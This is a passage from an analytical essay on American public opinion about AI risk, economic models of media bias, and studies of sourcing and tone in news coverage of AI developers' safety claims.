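The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters said extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

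That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. About 7% of the people who thought AI would probably end humanity gave it that priority, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else, and the difference may be due to rounding. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Another is that many of the 27% don't really believe what they said, since answering a pollster has no consequences for them. Or they may believe it but see nothing they can do about it, which would be Downs's problem again. We can't tell from the survey which of these explanations is right.

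The share of Americans who fear extinction also depends heavily on how the question is worded. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a "high risk" of it. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably say they were concerned in the Quinnipiac poll and still answer no to The Argument's question.

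People answer questions about AI policy much more emphatically than the 6% would suggest. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping it under human control, but respondents did not have to weigh AI against rent or health care. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of other countries. In the same week, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most of 2,051 adults thought the US must develop AI faster than China. Many people must hold both views, but only Reuters/Ipsos made respondents choose between safety and staying ahead.

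### Did a year of alarming news change minds?

General opinion of AI has not changed much. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest since March. The poll has a margin of error of 3 points. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin on the change is roughly 4 points, so the rise could easily be chance. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found that opinion moved in the opposite direction, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable in September to 46% and 45% in early October. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives barely changed between March (55%) and September (53%), though it had been 44% in April 2025.

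The longest survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, which in June 2026 asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). 52% were more concerned. The News International reported this as a sharp rise from 37% in 2021. The report is correct, but *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared, and that the figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since. A reader of the news story would naturally assume that recent events had caused the rise.

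Opinion did move on a local issue. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. Their expectations of AI's overall impact on the country hardly changed. But opposition to new data centres in respondents' own area rose from 49% to 61% across the full samples, and by a similar amount among the people interviewed twice. That fits Zaller's account of what catches people's attention, and it is discouraging for safety claims, most of which concern dangers that people can't see where they live.

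General opinion of AI may also be too unsettled for small monthly changes to mean much. Half of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI neither positive nor negative for society. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone picked a side, and 57% said it was bad, 18 points more than in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The difference probably comes mostly from people without a firm view.

### Is it reasonable to distrust them all?

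Most Americans distrust AI companies. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had "not so much" trust or none at all in the companies' leaders, and 3% said they had a lot. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February, summarized in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), found that 59% distrusted the companies. When Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed, 43% said the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public.

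People are right to ignore reassurances that a company would give whether or not they were true, but they aren't justified in treating each one as a lie and thinking worse of the company for it. The polls can't distinguish people who ignore reassurances from people who disbelieve them, but they do show strong demand for better evidence. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported making companies disclose their safety test results, and the same share supported outside review before release. The survey offered no neutral answer, which inflates such figures, but 86% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll also wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

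People distrust some industries more than others. Verasight found that 37% thought AI companies did more harm than good, compared with 31% for drug companies, 51% for social media companies and 75% for tobacco companies. Amodei, quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), called the industry's problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades, and doubted that public relations could fix it. He thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that might, though a cure would show that AI is useful, not that a company tells the truth about its safeguards.

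Some of the distrust must come from people who don't know enough to judge but weren't offered that answer. Quinnipiac's March question offered "don't know enough" as an answer and 46% chose it, whereas all but 2% answered the September question on trust. The questions differ, so this comparison is only suggestive. But ignorance can't explain all of the distrust, because 64% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI said that its leaders don't represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more likely to say that the leaders do represent their interests, though only 9% said so.

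Distrust of everyone can persist after the reasons for it are gone. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* cites genetically modified food, which 27% of Americans thought safe in 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey had judged it safe. The article argues that most people can't assess the evidence on such technologies and rely instead on their confidence in the institutions behind them. That is sensible when the institutions differ in reliability and people know which ones are reliable, but most people don't know this about AI developers.

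This weakens the reward for good conduct. Suppose an audit costs a developer $5 million, and a million people are choosing a chatbot, each worth $100 to the company they choose. Suppose also that passing the audit would win over a fifth of the people who hear about it and connect it with the right company. If half of the million make that connection, the audit brings in $10 million, twice what it cost. If only a tenth do, it brings in $2 million, and the company is better off spending the money on advertising. Raising or lowering trust in the whole industry would not change this calculation.

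General distrust could still lead to laws that bind every developer, which may be the more promising route. But people don't trust lawmakers much either. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. And as long as only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues, politicians can ignore other voters' views on it with little electoral risk.

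## What does competition for audiences do to claims nobody can check?

Readers who can't check a safety claim have to rely on the outlet that reports it. They usually can't check the outlet either, so they judge it partly by whether its stories seem plausible. An outlet that depends on their trust or clicks therefore has a reason to tell them what they already believe.

### Why a good reputation can require bad reporting

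*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) showed that this can happen even if readers want only the truth and outlets want only profit. In its model, some outlets are better informed than others, and readers don't know which. A reader who sees a newspaper announce cold fusion will reasonably conclude that it has made a mistake, and trust it less.

A reader is 90% sure that a new AI model is risky. She thinks an outlet is equally likely to be well informed and always right, or poorly informed and right 60% of the time. She expects a well-informed outlet to report "risky" 90% of the time and a poorly informed one to do so 58% of the time, either because the model is risky and the outlet got it right (0.9 × 0.6) or because it is safe and the outlet got it wrong (0.1 × 0.4). A report of "risky" therefore makes her more confident that the outlet is well informed. A report of "safe"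 makes her much less confident, because she expects it 10% of the time from a well-informed outlet and 42% of the time from a poorly informed one.

| Her trust that the outlet is well informed (50% before the report) | After "risky" | After "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| The truth stays unknown | 61% | 19% |
| The truth comes out and the outlet was right | 63% | 63% |
| The truth comes out and the outlet was wrong | 0% | 0% |

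The unwelcome report lowers her belief that the model is risky from 90% to about 69%, but it also makes her lose most of her trust in the outlet.

Now consider a poorly informed outlet whose evidence points to "safe". If it had no opinion beforehand, it is 60% confident in that finding. Printing the finding is better for its reputation than printing "risky" only if the truth has more than a 77% chance of coming out, assuming that readers take its reports at face value. Even an outlet that was certain of its facts would need a 40% chance, if it cared about nothing except its reputation. (Gentzkow and Shapiro assume that well-informed outlets always report honestly.)

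Readers would notice if an outlet never contradicted them. If poorly informed outlets never printed "safe", only well-informed outlets would print it, and readers would trust the report completely. Some poorly informed outlets would then start printing it again. So in the model, poorly informed outlets suppress only some of their unwelcome findings. For readers less certain than the one above, a formula gives the share. If a reader is 70% sure, a poorly informed outlet's evidence is right 80% of the time and readers never learn the truth, the outlet misreports 21% of the findings that contradict her. If she is 75% sure, it misreports 29%. This misreporting can leave everyone worse off, including the outlet, which could charge more for its news if it were forced to be honest.

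The model predicts less bias where readers soon learn the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro point to weather forecasters, whose "20% chance of rain" is followed by rain about 20% of the time. The *New York Times* sports editors didn't favour New York's two football teams overall in their predictions from 1994 to 2000, although some local readers would surely have liked them to. Financial analysts, however, are more optimistic about companies whose earnings are hard to predict. That could be because their bias is hard to detect, but the researcher who found the pattern thought they were flattering companies in return for private information. Reporters who cover AI also need access to companies, so it matters which explanation is right, but these cases don't settle it.

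News outlets can face serious consequences if they are caught publishing claims they can't support. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, four CBS News employees resigned after the network based a 2004 story about President Bush's military service on documents that may have been forged.

### Which safety claims this affects

The direction of the bias depends on the audience. Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, so a general newspaper will find it easier to report that a company has misled people than that it has told the truth. Investors or AI enthusiasts may trust those leaders, and an outlet that serves these readers has a reason to reassure them. The strength of the bias depends on how likely readers are to learn the truth, which varies widely across the five kinds of safety claim.

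Outlets have the most reason to be accurate about what a model can do. A reporter who wrongly dismisses a new ability will look foolish within days. Wrongly reporting that a model lacks an ability is safer, because few readers will remember the report by the time somebody disproves it.

Anyone can compare a company's promise with its next system card, but in the model the truth counts as known only when the reader learns it. If no outlet publishes the comparison, outlets that wrongly praised the company or wrongly accused it of breaking its promise keep their reputations.

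Reporters take a much greater risk when they call a safeguard sound than when they call it weak. An attack may embarrass an outlet the week after it praises a filter, but an outlet that calls a filter weak is seldom proved wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model leaves this out because it assumes that good and bad news are equally likely to be verified. This difference in risk gives outlets with distrustful readers more reason to sound alarmed, and outlets with enthusiastic readers less reason to sound reassuring.

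Outlets have the strongest incentive to match their readers' beliefs when they cover developers' internal conduct and future risk, where the truth may never come out. An outlet that carefully reported that a company did run the tests it described would lose trust among suspicious readers, with little prospect of winning it back. On future risk, readers can judge an outlet by almost nothing except whether it agrees with them. This hurts a developer whose reassuring claims are true, because the outlets best placed to confirm them have little reason to do so.

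### Rivals who don't know either

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition can eliminate distortion if there are enough rivals, because an outlet that distorts a story risks having one of them expose it. But the rivals have to be independently owned, because outlets with a single owner and a shared reputation would confirm each other's mistakes. The model also assumes that rivals learn the truth for certain once the first report is out. That is reasonable if a newspaper has misquoted a system card, but not if the claim concerns tests that only the company's staff saw, because a second newspaper can't check the claim any more than the first could.

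Mullainathan and Shleifer (2004), in *The Market for News*, are more pessimistic because they assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. Outlets therefore slant the news, selecting or wording it to fit what their audience already believes, which they can do without lying. When unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can quote a gloomy economist under a headline about recession fears, while another quotes a cheerful stock market strategist under a headline about a turnaround. A long system card gives outlets plenty of material to slant in the same way.

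In their model a reader dislikes slant, with a weight χ, and dislikes stories that differ from her beliefs, with a weight φ. If all readers believe the same thing, the most profitable story is an average of that belief and the evidence:

story = (φ × belief + χ × evidence) ÷ (φ + χ)

Suppose that every reader rates the danger from a model at 8 on a ten-point scale, the evidence supports a rating of 4, and readers want news that matches their beliefs as much as they want news that matches the evidence. A newspaper with no competitors prints 6. A second newspaper would also print 6, because it would lose readers by printing 4. The two then compete on price, so readers get the same slanted news more cheaply. Adding more newspapers changes neither the slant nor the price.

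The result is different when readers disagree. If their beliefs are spread evenly from 2 to 8, a single newspaper aims for the middle and prints 4.5, close to the evidence. Two newspapers move apart, to 2.25 and 6.75, because similar products would force them to undercut each other's prices. The average reader is worse informed with two newspapers than with one. Someone who reads both can recover the whole story, because each prints the facts the other omits, but few people with little time for news will do that.

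Americans largely share a distrust of AI companies, so on this model competition would do little to correct it where a particular company deserved more trust. People disagree much more about whether AI could end humanity, so we should expect outlets at both extremes on that question.

Developers still have some influence over the result, because they supply much of the evidence. Outlets in the model slant the facts they receive but don't invent new ones, which gives an advantage to whoever provides the facts first. If a company's selective test results lowered the evidence from 4 to 2, the newspapers in the first example would print 5 instead of 6.

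### Do readers want the truth or agreement?

The two models give different explanations for why people choose news they agree with. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) distinguished between these explanations through experiments with more than 7,000 people who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. They told participants that Congress's budget office expected a minimum wage bill to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. They then told some participants that the *Boston Herald* had reported both figures, and others that it had reported only the job losses. (The *Herald* had published one article of each kind.) Everyone could then sign up for a newsletter of *Herald* articles.

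Both groups of voters considered the one-sided reporting less accurate. Sign-ups fell from 18.1% to 9.5% among Biden voters but hardly changed among Trump voters, who might be expected to welcome bad news about the bill. In a second experiment, the omission favoured the left. Sign-ups fell by about a quarter among Trump voters, while the smaller drop among Biden voters could have been chance. If people cared only about accuracy, sign-ups should have fallen in both groups in both experiments. But neither slant raised sign-ups in either group. Chopra and colleagues estimate that readers value accuracy and agreement with their own views about equally.

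The participants were choosing a free newsletter about economic policy, and people may feel less loyalty to a side on AI. Still, the result is moderately encouraging for accurate outlets. A distrustful reader might forgive a newspaper for omitting a company's good test results, but the omission alone probably wouldn't attract her.

### What gets watched and clicked

Outlets also compete through their choice of subjects. Zaller's *Market Demand for Civic Affairs News* examined the evening news on the American networks ABC, NBC and CBS in 1995 and 1996. An assistant rated stories from one to five for how useful they were to a citizen, and Zaller compared pairs of networks on the same day so that a dramatic event that raised every network's audience would not distort the result. A programme that scored one point higher than a rival for a month lost about 0.6 percentage points of audience relative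 to that rival. Each network reached roughly one household in ten at the time.

The networks actually differed by much less than one point, with ABC and NBC only 0.24 points apart on average. Zaller calculated that content explained about a quarter of a point of audience, whereas NBC gained 1.8 points over the period. More coverage of the O.J. Simpson murder trial also went with larger audiences, but that effect was close to what chance could produce. Zaller's results don't support critics' argument that serious viewers were leaving because the news was too trivial. They suggest that an editor would expect to lose some viewers by replacing a celebrity trial with a story about model testing.

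Online, editors can test which headline wording draws more clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 trials in which the website Upworthy showed randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These effects are small. If 100,000 people see a headline and the usual 1.39% click, one negative word brings in about 32 more readers. But a website that runs thousands of tests will still drift towards negative wording, even if nobody intends it to.

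Among negative emotions, words associated with sadness attracted clicks, words associated with fear reduced them, and the results for anger were inconclusive. The trials date from 2013 to 2015, and Upworthy was famous for clickbait, so other sites may differ. Still, the finding on fear is a reason to doubt that predictions of catastrophe always attract clicks.

The evidence specific to AI is anecdotal. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reports that a *Guardian* article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its counterpart on best-case scenarios, and that an essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website that day. Its author criticizes warnings about AI and chose examples that support her argument. The two *Guardian* articles also differed in much more than tone, whereas Upworthy's headlines all led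 to the same story.

Competition for audiences puts qualified claims at a disadvantage, whether the news is reassuring or alarming. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) found that readers in *Washington Post* headline tests clicked slightly more often on headlines with common words and simple structure. In a separate experiment, professional writers, including journalists, didn't show this preference, so they may not notice when a headline is putting readers off. Anthropic's statement that its model had not crossed a threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder, makes a poor headline. "Anthropic says model is safe" and "Anthropic can't rule out danger" are both simpler, but each leaves out half of what the company said. Readers' preference for simple headlines, together with the extra clicks for negative words, makes it hard for editors to keep Zaller's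 burglar alarm from ringing too often.

### Advertisers and subscribers

An outlet that sells advertising earns money from every page view, even when the article disappoints the reader, but one that sells subscriptions has to keep readers satisfied enough to keep paying. *Engagement vs. Commitment* (Yan and Miller, 2026) studies a newspaper whose subscription costs about $35 a month. If a page view brought in two cents of advertising, a subscriber who stayed for a year would be worth 21,000 views. An inflated headline that attracted 20,000 extra views would then lose money if it drove away one such subscriber.

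Yan and Miller followed registered readers of a leading European daily newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s to measure how emotionally charged, us-against-them articles affected reading time and subscriptions. Because people who choose such articles may differ from other readers, they used weeks when the newspaper happened to publish more such articles on topics a reader already followed. One more click a week on a charged article raised time on the site by about 12% but had no detectable effect on subscriptions. They also compared readers in the newspaper's home country, which held an election, with readers in a neighbouring country, which did not. Around the election, each extra click on a charged article lowered the weekly chance of subscribing by 1.6 percentage points and made existing subscribers more likely to leave.

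That last estimate can't be taken literally for a typical reader, whose baseline chance of subscribing in a given week was only 0.63%. It applies to people whose reading changed because of the election, and its direction is more believable than its size. Yan and Miller also found that people read more articles opposed to their political leanings when the newspaper published more of them, which is some evidence against the idea that people want only agreement. But this newspaper was known for covering both sides, which is presumably part of why its readers chose it.

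Many specialist outlets rely on subscriptions, and they probably have better incentives to report safety claims accurately. Some of their readers work in the field and will notice a misread test result the same morning. This provides the quick verification that Gentzkow and Shapiro's model requires. However, a newsletter with 10,000 subscribers paying $100 a year loses $100,000 if a tenth of them cancel over an article they dislike. If nearly all its subscribers think that AI is dangerous, or that the danger is exaggerated, subscription income could make the newsletter more slanted. Yan and Miller's newspaper had politically varied readers, so we can't infer from their results how such a newsletter would behave.

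Subscriptions also keep good reporting away from most of the public. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Freethink, argues that shallow or sensational technology stories are cheaper to produce and often draw more attention, while the best work tends to appear in specialist publications. A general newspaper could pay for such work, but readers with only a passing interest in AI are unlikely to subscribe to read it.

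### Reporters have their own standards

Journalists don't simply maximize their audience. Zaller concluded that the networks offered slightly more serious news than viewers wanted, which fits his view that reporters care about impressing their colleagues. An AI reporter may spend a month checking a company's claim about its testing because other reporters will admire the result, even if a story about a strange chatbot conversation would get more readers.

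Professional standards can also make uncheckable claims harder to judge. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro 2016) models readers who can't distinguish facts from an interested party's claims and who suspect that some journalists secretly serve one side. In this model, an honest journalist who reports that the evidence all points one way looks like a partisan, so she protects her reputation by giving both sides. Interested parties know this and supply her with something to quote. They have the most reason to do so when the evidence is clearly against them, because a balanced story then serves them much better than an accurate one.

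Shapiro's main example is climate change. From 1995 to 2004, 69% of American television news segments on human-caused warming gave roughly equal attention to both sides, long after most climate scientists had agreed. He admits that the model goes too far, because readers in the model often learn nothing, whereas the real public eventually accepted that smoking causes cancer. Equal attention could help a developer that answers a well-supported criticism of its safeguards with a technical-sounding denial, or a critic with a weak case against a careful developer. As a remedy, Shapiro proposes that journalists disclose their leanings, since a known enthusiast for AI who reports a serious failure is unlikely to be serving the company's opponents. Many newsrooms' ethics codes discourage or forbid such political disclosures.

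These models concern what outlets choose to emphasize, and they explain little about misunderstanding. A reporter who reads that an AI model refuses 94% of harmful test requests may write that 6% of users receive dangerous answers. She isn't trying to please anyone, and she would make the same mistake at an outlet funded by subscribers. She needs an employer willing to pay for the time it takes to ask someone who understands the test.

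## Who gets quoted in AI coverage, and how critical is it?

A reporter who doesn't understand a company's safety test can ask someone who does, but the easiest person to reach often works for the company. Researchers have counted the people quoted in AI news and rated the tone of the articles. Some conclude that industry leads the coverage, and others that it is cautious. Both can be true, because a newspaper can quote mostly company staff and still write sceptically about what they say.

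### Industry voices

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), which examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets, provides the best-known evidence of industry's dominance. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products (including running shoes and sex robots), announcements and initiatives. Elon Musk appeared in 12% of the articles. Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem a product addressed. About a third of the sources came from industry, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as came from universities and six times as many as came from government.

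These figures predate ChatGPT by four years, and some of the articles they cover, such as one about running shoes, contain no safety claims. But industry was even more prominent in the *New York Times* in early 2024. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of its AI articles from January to March worked in commercial technology. Among everyone the articles mentioned, 61% worked in the industry and 3.5% in civil society organisations. We can't conclude that industry's share doubled in six years, because the two studies covered different countries and counted differently. Barakat's 67% also doesn't distinguish executives answering accusations from executives promoting products.

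The *Times* also labelled company insiders and outsiders differently. In articles about what a technology could do, the "experts" were typically company insiders. The paper called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert", and tended to present other academics and campaigners as sceptics, sometimes without naming them. If an article calls an OpenAI vice-president only an "AI expert", readers can't allow for his interest in saying that a model is safe. Barakat gives examples of this labelling but no count, so we don't know how common it was.

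### Which academics count as experts

Quoting more professors would help less than one might expect. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, up to September 2019. The 49 with ties to industry received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Per person, they were mentioned about nine times as often as the others. A statistical model that adjusted for factors such as citations and career length estimated that they were mentioned 35 times as often in Britain and 21 times as often in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain.

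Academics' citation counts had no detectable effect on how often they appeared in the news. In each country, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the academics received none.

In interviews, British technology journalists gave ordinary reasons for this. They have little time, so they go back to people who have given them quick, usable quotes before. They also take ideas and names from press releases and from each other's articles, and one tabloid reporter described reworking material that another outlet had published. Technology companies have larger press offices than universities. But part of the pattern may instead arise because companies hire professors who are already famous.

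Readers need to know when a professor giving an opinion of a Google model also has a part-time post at Google, even if the opinion is honest. The Reuters Institute's researchers counted mentions but did not record whether the articles disclosed such ties.

### How critical the articles are

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the main evidence that coverage is cautious. The study examined 208 articles that three American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Each article discussed AI in its title or first paragraph. Three graduate students recorded whether each article focused more on AI's benefits or its drawbacks, and they agreed closely when they coded the same articles.

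Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Few articles contained grandiose predictions, usually in a sentence or two connected with someone developing the product. More contained complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises, and over half mentioned technical shortcomings. Only a few mentioned a threat to human existence.

| | Articles | Mainly costs | Mainly benefits |
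|---|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* | 48 | 50% | 29% |
| *New York Times* | 60 | 43% | 38% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 100 | 27% | 58% |
| Cites only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 21% | 71% |
| Cites them and others | 115 | 32% | 46% |
| Cites nobody with a stake | 41 | 71% | 12% |

The *Journal* supplied nearly half of the articles. Among the rest, costs dominated in 46% and benefits in 34%, roughly the reverse of the overall result. A business newspaper's readers may welcome good news about AI, though the *Journal* also published some of the sharpest criticism of AI hype.

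A quarter of the articles cited only people with a stake in the product, a group that includes university researchers describing their own systems. These articles were much more favourable than the rest, but that doesn't prove the choice of sources changed their tone. A reporter covering a useful new product will naturally call its maker, while one covering a wrongful arrest will call the victim's lawyer. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among the articles that cited only interested parties, drawbacks dominated in 38% of those in the *Times* but only 7% of those in the *Journal*.

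More recent coverage in Denmark was more favourable. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 1,189 articles from 2025 and kept the 498 that linked AI to a Danish company. They rated 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative, judging only by the headline and subheading. Trade publications were more positive than national newspapers, and articles about companies that did not use AI were rare. The study covers businesses that use AI, so it provides little evidence of how reporters treat AI developers' claims.

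Counting favourable and unfavourable articles can also miss what they have in common. Magalhães and Smit examined the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less plain hype than critics often allege, but all three newspapers tended to present AI as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this framing served the interests of large technology companies. This interpretation is plausible because readers who think AI will arrive whatever anyone does have less reason to care whether a company keeps a promise to pause.

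### Describing models as if they were people

An article's wording can also obscure who is responsible for a failure. "The chatbot ignored its safety rules" directs attention to the software, while "the company's safeguards failed" directs it to the people who built them. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) looked for descriptions of AI as human-like in 18,032 articles that 15 English-language outlets published between 2022 and 2024. They used a program to select the 1,631 articles that were mainly about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and then read the 2,188 sentences in which such a model was the grammatical subject.

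About 45% of these articles presented the models as acting on their own, but only 8.8% suggested that they think or understand, and none attributed feelings to them. This humanizing language varied more by outlet than by region, and was unusually common in the *New York Times*, the *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP. It wasn't always flattering, since calling a chatbot a "bullshitter" also treats it as a person. Sentences that denied a model could act for itself were rare, at about 6%.

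ChatGPT appeared in 82.5% of the articles about language models, while Anthropic's Claude appeared in 2.5%. Coverage in those years therefore did little to help readers tell one developer from another.

### Which dangers the news covers

Safety claims are often about catastrophic misuse or loss of control, but most news about AI's harms concerns other things. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 42,853 English-language online articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and summarise the negative effects of AI described in each article, and it found such effects in 16,312 articles. Half of these covered risks to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters and rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk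 appeared in 7% of the 16,312, or less than 3% of all the articles collected.

GPT-4o often classified harms differently from the researchers. On a sample of 1,060, it scored 0.60 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, and about 15% of its answers were plainly wrong. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories it recognised best. They left out the category for failures of the systems themselves, the one closest to developers' claims about safeguards.

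Their other study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), has such a category, and its classification is more reliable. It covers the same period in six countries. In the United States, 20% of the articles that reported any harm covered system safety, failures and limitations, compared with 37% for social, economic and environmental harms and 31% for malicious use. The safety category is broad, ranging from chatbots that are easy to trick to machines that escape human control. Israel's share in that category was similar, at 21%. The countries differed more on social and economic harms, which appeared in 45% of South African articles and 25% of Israeli ones.

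Left- and right-leaning American outlets covered different dangers within the same categories of AI harm. On system safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable models and easily broken safeguards, while right-leaning ones focused on extinction and loss of control. Malicious use appeared in 43% of the harm articles in right-leaning outlets and 36% of those in left-leaning ones, but the right-leaning coverage was often about officials using AI to suppress conservative opinion, and the left-leaning coverage was about far-right propaganda. A reader who follows only one side could read a lot about AI risk and still not hear about a safeguard that failed.

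In both studies, most of the articles the researchers tried to download were behind paywalls or no longer online, so the results describe free news better than subscription newspapers. This makes the results more relevant to people who spend little time on the news.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about AI coverage comes from conflating sources with tone. About three quarters of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied cited someone from a company, which fits the claim that industry leads the coverage, but the articles contained little hype.

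The remaining differences depend partly on how researchers code the articles. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) tested this in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* by coding the same 1,588 articles twice. The articles came from eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers and were published between November 2020 and November 2022. Eleven trained people first recorded each interpretation of AI in an article, who offered it, and whether it was favourable. The researchers then coded the articles again using software that extracts names and sorts articles by topic and emotional tone.

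On progress and the economy, the two subjects where the difference was clearest, the human coders found mostly favourable views and the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The software can't identify who holds which opinion, and it can score an article praising a cancer-detection program as unfavourable because the article contains many gloomy words. The two methods also disagreed about who was speaking. The human coders attributed 63% of the interpretations to journalists, 13% to business people, 12% to scientists and 3% to politicians. The software attributed 33% to politicians and only 15% to journalists, because it counted anyone an article named as doing something, whether or not they expressed a view, and reporters seldom name themselves.

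Even the human coders' result can be summarized in two ways, depending on whether journalists are counted. One could say that journalists dominate the debate, but if they are excluded, business people account for about 36% of the remaining voices, close to the share in the 2018 British study.

The choice of search terms also affects the results. Vicsek and colleagues found some drawback of AI in at least 64% of their articles, while Allaham and colleagues found a negative effect in about 40% of theirs. Vicsek and colleagues required AI to be a central topic, whereas Allaham and colleagues searched for keywords and so collected many articles that mentioned AI only in passing. The Danish study coded only headlines, which misses any caveats in the article text but may be the better measure for readers who never get past the headline.

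The choice of outlet can reverse a result, as the *Journal* shows. The effect of the period is much harder to isolate because none of these studies applied the same tone coding to the same outlets before and after ChatGPT. The number of AI articles in the three American newspapers peaked in 2019, fell, and then rose sharply in 2023, so Vicsek and colleagues sampled an unusually quiet year. A review of 30 studies, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found that most reported "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* describes a shift in established American outlets from early optimism to more mixed coverage. That shift probably happened, but we can't say how large it was.

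Differences in what researchers counted and which outlets they chose explain more of the disagreement between studies than any demonstrated change in coverage over time. There is fairly strong evidence that AI companies and people with ties to them get a large share of the attention, but weaker evidence that journalists repeat their statements uncritically, at least for large newspapers.

### Did anyone check whether the claims were true?

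None of these studies measured whether reporters judged developers' safety claims correctly. If a newspaper reported 100 safety claims, half of them true, and treated 50 sceptically, a study of tone would count 50% of its coverage as critical, whether those 50 were all the false claims or an even mix of true and false ones. Readers could use the newspaper's scepticism to tell true claims from false ones only in the first case.

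Two studies measured things related to accuracy, but neither followed a claim to see whether it held up. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether an article cited anyone without a stake in the product. Citing such a person is a necessary step towards checking a claim, but it doesn't show that anyone checked it. *Framing Generative AI* (2026) examined whom the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* held responsible for causing and solving ethical problems with AI, and found that they blamed society-level causes more often than individuals.

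There is also no count of how often reporters return to a claim later. In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, said that AI coverage lacks follow-up reporting. Questions such as whether a product worked take time to answer, and by then newsrooms have moved on to the next release. In the same article, Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news, said that reporters tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. These are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they fit the evidence on time pressure from the Reuters Institute's interviews. Vestergaard and colleagues also urge reporters to test companies' promises about AI in practice.

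The lack of follow-up probably does the most damage to coverage of safeguards and promises. On release day, a reporter can only report a company's claim that its filter works or its promise to publish test results. The useful story comes weeks or months later, when somebody has broken the filter or the results haven't appeared. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic*, also quoted by Straight Arrow, wants reporters to focus on what AI can do now rather than on hypotheticals. That would improve coverage of capabilities, but reporters would still need to check later whether companies kept their promises.

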